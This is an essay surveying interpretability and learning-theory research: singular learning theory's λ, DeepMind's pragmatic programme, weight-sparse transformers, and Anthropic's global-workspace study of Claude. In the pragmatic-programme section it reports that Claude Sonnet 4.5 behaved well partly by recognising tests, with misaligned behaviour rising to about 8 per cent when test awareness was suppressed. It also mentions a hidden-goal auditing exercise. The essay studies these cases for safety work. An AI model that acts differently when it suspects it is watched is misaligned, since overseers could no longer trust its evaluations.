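A low λ means that the solution tolerates imprecise weights, so *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) treats λ as a measure of how simple a model is. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that a smooth change of coordinates leaves λ the same. λ therefore has the advantage of not depending on an arbitrary way of writing down the weights.

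Watanabe's theory connects λ with learning. A Bayesian learner gives every setting of the weights a probability and revises it as data arrive. After n examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of approximately

n · L + λ · log n

where L is the loss of the best solution in the region. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 30. After 10,000 examples the simple solution wins, by 5,092 to 5,176. After 100,000 the complex one wins, by 49,345 to 50,115. The probabilities depend exponentially on these numbers, so the learner switches abruptly, at about 20,000 examples. The theory thus predicts that learning should go through stages, with sudden moves to solutions that are more accurate but less simple.

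### What the coefficient has shown

Researchers can calculate λ from a description of a network only for very simple designs. As recently as 2026, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* derived upper bounds for networks with three layers and reported that one existing formula can be far from the known values. For a language model, researchers have to estimate λ after training. They let the weights move at random around the trained solution, with a pull towards low loss, and measure how much the loss rises on average. This estimate describes one particular trained model, so it isn't a prediction made before anyone looked inside.

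According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), changes in the estimated coefficient mark stages of learning in small transformers. Researchers have also refined the coefficient by letting only one component vary, such as a single attention head. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* credits this version with tracing how heads in transformer language models differentiate and specialise. A change in the coefficient might reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought to define, whereas Olsson and colleagues had to define an induction head before they could watch one form.

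Susceptibilities add information about the data. *Structural Inference* (2025), which applies them to small language models, shows that a susceptibility is closely related to a rate of change:

(λ of a component on slightly altered data − λ of the component on the original data) / size of the alteration

If adding a little computer code to the data changed this value greatly for one head and hardly at all for another, the first head would probably have more to do with code. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to link data to internal structure. Susceptibilities indicate which components are sensitive to which kinds of data, but a researcher still has to find out what those components compute.

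In these studies, the theory suggested beforehand that training would have stages and that λ would help to find them. It didn't predict which stages a language model would go through, when they would happen or which heads would take part.

### Bayesian learners and local steps

A common objection is that networks aren't Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner compares all possible weights at once, so it can switch to a distant solution as soon as that solution becomes more probable. Gradient descent takes small steps from its current weights and might never reach the solution that is most probable under the formula. Simon and colleagues also name the Bayesian emphasis as one difference between this programme and their own.

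Part of the reply is that λ doesn't depend on how the network learned. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines it by volume alone and treats the Bayesian derivation as background, so researchers can measure it wherever gradient descent ends up. This justifies using λ as a measurement, but it doesn't support the prediction about which solution a network will learn. That prediction needs ordinary training to behave enough like a Bayesian learner. Training on small batches is noisy, and theorists often model it as a random process, so like a Bayesian learner it might tend to end up in large regions of good solutions. Experiments with real optimisers are needed to test whether it does so closely enough for the formula to hold.

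*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* raises a more practical objection. Near a trained network, any estimate of λ depends mostly on how steeply the loss rises in each direction, which researchers can measure by simpler means. They would have to compare λ with those simpler measures to find out whether singular learning theory adds anything. Checking what a change in λ means is also hard, because researchers don't have a list of the mechanisms in a language model trained on ordinary text. They could plant a mechanism, as Jerpelea planted a variable, and test whether they can detect it from λ when they can't from the simpler measures.

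## How far has each route got in practice?

Researchers also judge their own progress when they decide what to work on next. Groups on both routes have recently changed or narrowed their goals, and their reasons show what people with direct experience think is achievable. This evidence is imperfect, since a group may drop promising work only because it expects the results to come too late.

### From full explanations to useful ones

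Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and led the study of addition modulo 113, once hoped that the field would fully reverse-engineer neural networks. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said this was probably out of reach. He used to see a small chance that interpretability would matter enormously, and now saw a large chance that it would matter moderately. He thinks models are too complex and messy for interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and he doesn't expect any other approach to guarantee it either.

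Nanda's own work on small networks is a reason for caution. According to Wiblin's summary, he said that the paper he wrote with Chughtai and Chan on networks trained on groups needed two follow-ups to correct its errors. He added, "I think I believe the third paper, but I'm not entirely sure".

His team explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025. It starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then picks a proxy task, a version of the problem that can be measured on today's models. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail.

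The team's main example comes from Anthropic, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses it to argue for the new approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The 8 per cent may not be the true rate, because the method only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the test. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about an experiment on a later model, Claude Mythos, which showed that suppression had some effect but not how much awareness was left.

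The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features, and now thinks that it learned little this way. It learned more by testing whether a classifier built from a few autoencoder features performs better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, as it should if those features are closer to the model's real concepts. The classifier generally did not perform better. The team still thinks autoencoders are useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a model's representation of whether it can recall facts about a given person or thing.

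*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also lists obstacles to full reverse engineering. Autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't reveal what the part normally does. Models also increasingly act over many steps, using tools and sampling their own text, so the algorithm to be explained is much longer. The team doesn't rule out eventual success at full reverse engineering, and it doesn't ask others to stop. But it wants its research to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five, so its decision is stronger evidence about the pace of the bottom-up route than about what the route could eventually achieve.

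The pragmatic programme needs less to carry over between models than the older one did. Its techniques have to work in the next model, but the same circuits don't have to appear there. Sonnet 4.5 is useful to the team as a stand-in for more capable models that don't exist yet. Methods such as steering also worked in Mamba, so it is safer to assume that techniques carry over than to assume the universality hypothesis.

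### The case for continued ambition

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he presents as his personal opinion. He compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the combined results can mislead. Understanding the mechanism is more like using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. That understanding would matter most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is scheming and that it isn't.

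He also argues that knowing why a safety method works gives us a better chance of knowing whether it will keep working on advanced AI, which will probably look very different from current models. If we know only that the method has worked so far, we may get no warning before it fails.

A sceptic replied in the comments that full understanding is unattainable even for a single question about a model. To be certain of an answer, researchers would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which would require knowing nearly everything about the model. If a strong but incomplete argument is enough, it isn't clear how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one. The commenter still wanted ambitious work to continue, because it seems more likely to apply to very different systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the pragmatic and ambitious programmes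 as two of six separate orientations.

Others object to the pragmatic programme's way of choosing problems. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and thinks they would have done worse by considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Neither argument has much to do with neural networks in particular. Gao's case is stronger because his team has a method and measurements to support it.

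### Training a network to be readable

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so every neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a network has only a few connections, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

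They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value over the training data. Circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted Python equally well. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

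One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections, while its parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in this task.

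Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It has a detector for opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far. A second head then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. This is a poor way to count, because the average also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15:

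| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One, wrong |
| Simple list after a comment containing a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two, wrong |

The numbers here are invented, but Gao and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict both mistakes, and the full sparse model made them. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, so studying one kind of network helped the researchers predict the behaviour of another. The dense models may not average brackets with the same kind of circuit, though, since other ways of counting could also fail on long lists.

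The researchers explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They were less sure of the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. Some circuit parts also respond to other things in ordinary code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, tests single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one by one, which isn't true of dense models such as Pythia 70M.

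Making a model more readable makes it much less capable. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the model worse at predicting text. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more readable and better at predicting text, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an equally capable dense one. Gao and colleagues don't expect to build a frontier model this way.

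They hope instead to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and to learn which motifs to look for in larger dense ones. This plan depends on sparse and dense models sharing motifs, which is a new version of the universality hypothesis. As a preliminary test, they trained a sparse model together with a dense one, using learned maps to translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect. Since training had pushed the sparse model to match this dense model, these experiments can't show that two models trained separately would have matching circuits.

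### How much of a large model anyone can explain

There is no accepted figure for how much of a large model's behaviour existing explanations recover. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao describes two kinds of test. One replaces a feature's activations with values predicted from a written explanation of the feature. The other, causal scrubbing, replaces activations that shouldn't matter if the explanation of a circuit is right. If the explanation is complete, the model should perform as well as before. He reports that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest such measures researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones.

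The weaker measures give higher numbers, but for narrower claims. The 77 per cent for GPT-2's copy-suppressing head and the 80 per cent threshold for Tigges and colleagues' circuits each apply to a single head or task. For larger models, Anthropic's circuit tracing graphs the features involved in a single answer. Gao and colleagues point out that the method doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that researchers have to repeat the analysis for each prompt to get a clean result.

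An overall percentage would also be hard to interpret, because it would depend on which texts researchers tested and how much they cared about rare behaviour. Wiblin pointed out in his interview with Nanda that if researchers understood 90 per cent of a model, deception could still be in the other 10. The DeepMind team would rather judge explanations by what people can do with them. In one exercise that both sources describe, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked others to find it. According to Wiblin's summary, the teams with sparse autoencoders won. Success at such a task shows that a tool is useful, but not how much of the model remains unexplained.

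### What the theorists now say

The top-down route has also had disappointments. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* who still believes in the kind of theory MIRI sought writes that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and various others no longer think such fundamental progress is plausible. The commenter, who disagrees with them, is reporting their views second-hand and doesn't say whether they lost confidence in the theory itself or in having enough time to develop it. Only the former would be evidence against the top-down route as a way of understanding networks.

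Wentworth has published an assessment of his own programme nearly every year. At the end of 2022, he thought the theory was advancing considerably faster than expected and its application slightly more slowly. The next attempt to apply it was an image editor, which he and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build in late 2023 and early 2024. It was meant to let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network, for example to move one person's head without disturbing the rest of the picture. It didn't work well, and they learned so little from the failure that they came to regard the project as a major mistake. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

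At the end of 2024, he reported that they would need to become three or four times as productive to feel roughly on track. He had mostly given up hope that the rest of the field would soon agree on shared foundations and speed up, and he put the chance of a good outcome for AI below 50 per cent. A year later, in *The Plan*, he called natural latents a major foothold but said that he and Lorell did not yet know what the next one would look like. One open problem is to explain the laws that relate one summary of a system to another, as the gas laws relate pressure to temperature.

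*The Plan* now includes a second approach, which starts from networks instead of physical systems. Researchers would train networks of several architectures on images or video, work out how each represents the world, and look for regularities that hold across all of them. Wentworth prefers images to text because text is already a human description of the world. He considers this approach less developed than the first. It would need the same comparisons between architectures that bottom-up researchers have begun to make, so his programme now depends partly on their success. He still thinks they should spend less time on language models.

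Theorists of learning are more optimistic, but they too describe a large gap between aims and results. Simon and colleagues call current understanding primitive and acknowledge that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning. They want a mature theory to remove most of the trial and error from choosing training settings, help people design datasets, and give safety work a rigorous basis. The rule for transferring learning rates from small models to large ones is real progress towards the first goal, but theorists have made much less progress on the other two.

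### A global workspace in Claude

Anthropic's work on Claude tests a different kind of theory. Some cognitive scientists think the brain has a global workspace, a limited set of contents that many parts of the brain can use at once. A person can report these contents and reason with them, while most other processing is automatic. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on networks of neurons. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which claims that a language model contains something with a similar function.

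The researchers looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words, using a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For a word w and the activations h at some layer, it calculates roughly

direction(w) = average over many prompts of ∂ score(w) / ∂h

The fraction is the rate at which the model's tendency to say w rises as h changes. In a single prompt, this rate depends heavily on context. As Astral Codex Ten explains, "enemy" might make a model more likely to say "France" in a passage about the Napoleonic Wars, though the two ideas have no general connection. Averaging across prompts removes most of these chance associations and leaves a direction that tends to make the model say "France" whatever the subject. The researchers call the space these directions pick out the J-space. According to Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), it occupies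 a band of intermediate layers.

Astral Codex Ten describes several of the experiments. When researchers asked Claude what it was thinking about, its answers matched the concepts active in its J-space, and when they inserted a concept there, Claude reported that one. When they asked Claude to think about a topic without mentioning it, the topic became active in the J-space. They then asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. The concept "France" became active, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer, "the euro". Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answer to China's currency.

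The match with Claude's reports is less surprising than it sounds, because the lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says. The currency experiment is better evidence, because the definition of the lens doesn't require Claude to use the direction for saying "France" as an intermediate step towards a different word. But the experiment might show only that models pass intermediate results forward, which Kale and colleagues had also found in hybrid models. To establish a workspace, researchers also need to show that J-space is a limited and privileged part of the model's activity. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) presents the contrast between such a part and automatic processing as central to the comparison with the brain.

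Part of the resemblance may also come from the architecture. Every layer of a transformer or Mamba can read what earlier layers added to the residual stream, so anything written there is widely available by design. If training produces a workspace in any capable language model, similar experiments should find one in Mamba and in transformers from other developers.

The reported experiments were on Claude, and there seems to be no full replication on another company's model. *J-Space*, a tutorial on the site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. This shows that outsiders can use the lens, but a small example can't establish all the properties of a workspace. The work on Jacobian directions in language and vision models suggests that such directions recur across models, but it compared the directions and not their role in reasoning.

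Dehaene and Naccache were among the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They discussed the work with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic over several rounds before publication, and the team revised its report partly in response to their questions. This probably improved the tests, but it also means their commentary is not a fully independent check. They and Anthropic compare the findings with theories of conscious access, which concerns what a system can report and use. *J-Space* points out that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

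The study is a promising way of combining theory and dissection. Researchers used the theory to decide which functions to look for together, and they could have failed to find them. The theory didn't predict the layers, the directions or the size of the workspace, whereas computational mechanics predicted the exact shape of belief states. It also doesn't predict which architectures should develop a workspace or when in training one should form, because it came from the study of brains.

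### Biology and physics

Simon and colleagues propose a more lasting division of labour, in which interpretability would be the biology of deep learning and their theory of training would be its physics. Nanda also compares interpretability to biology. He told Wiblin that training resembles evolution, since both improve a system in small steps without making it understandable, and that biology is fruitful even though it lacks the elegant laws of physics.

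In this partnership, a theory of training would predict when interpretability's assumptions hold. It might show, for instance, whether dense networks approximate larger sparse ones, an idea that helped motivate the weight-sparse transformers. Simon and colleagues also hope that theory will identify the variables that matter in large models, which would help regulators describe what they are regulating.

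Interpretability research would give theorists facts to explain, such as when previous-token heads form during the training of Pythia models. If theorists could derive this timing, they should also be able to predict how it would change with a different dataset or batch size, and interpretability researchers could train small models to test the prediction.

The comparison with physics and biology also suggests a limit. The laws of physics constrain every animal, but nobody can derive the anatomy of a dog from them. Simon and colleagues say that their theory should leave out detail, as a useful map does. It may therefore explain why a type of mechanism forms without identifying the components that implement it in a particular network. That would make it more useful for building a theory of architectures than for deciding whether a particular model is deceptive.

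Researchers have begun to combine the two routes on a small scale. On modular addition, a proof by He and colleagues followed what interpretability researchers had found in trained networks, while on belief states the theory came first. Both successes depended on knowing exactly how the data was generated, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

Contact between the two communities is growing too. Gao lists singular learning theory and computational mechanics among the promising directions for ambitious interpretability. A June 2026 retrospective on a workshop about statistical physics for ambitious interpretability links to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao and colleagues also thank Eric Michaud, one of Simon's co-authors, for discussions of the sparse transformers. These contacts are early, and Simon and colleagues still describe cooperation mainly as something they hope to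 bring about.
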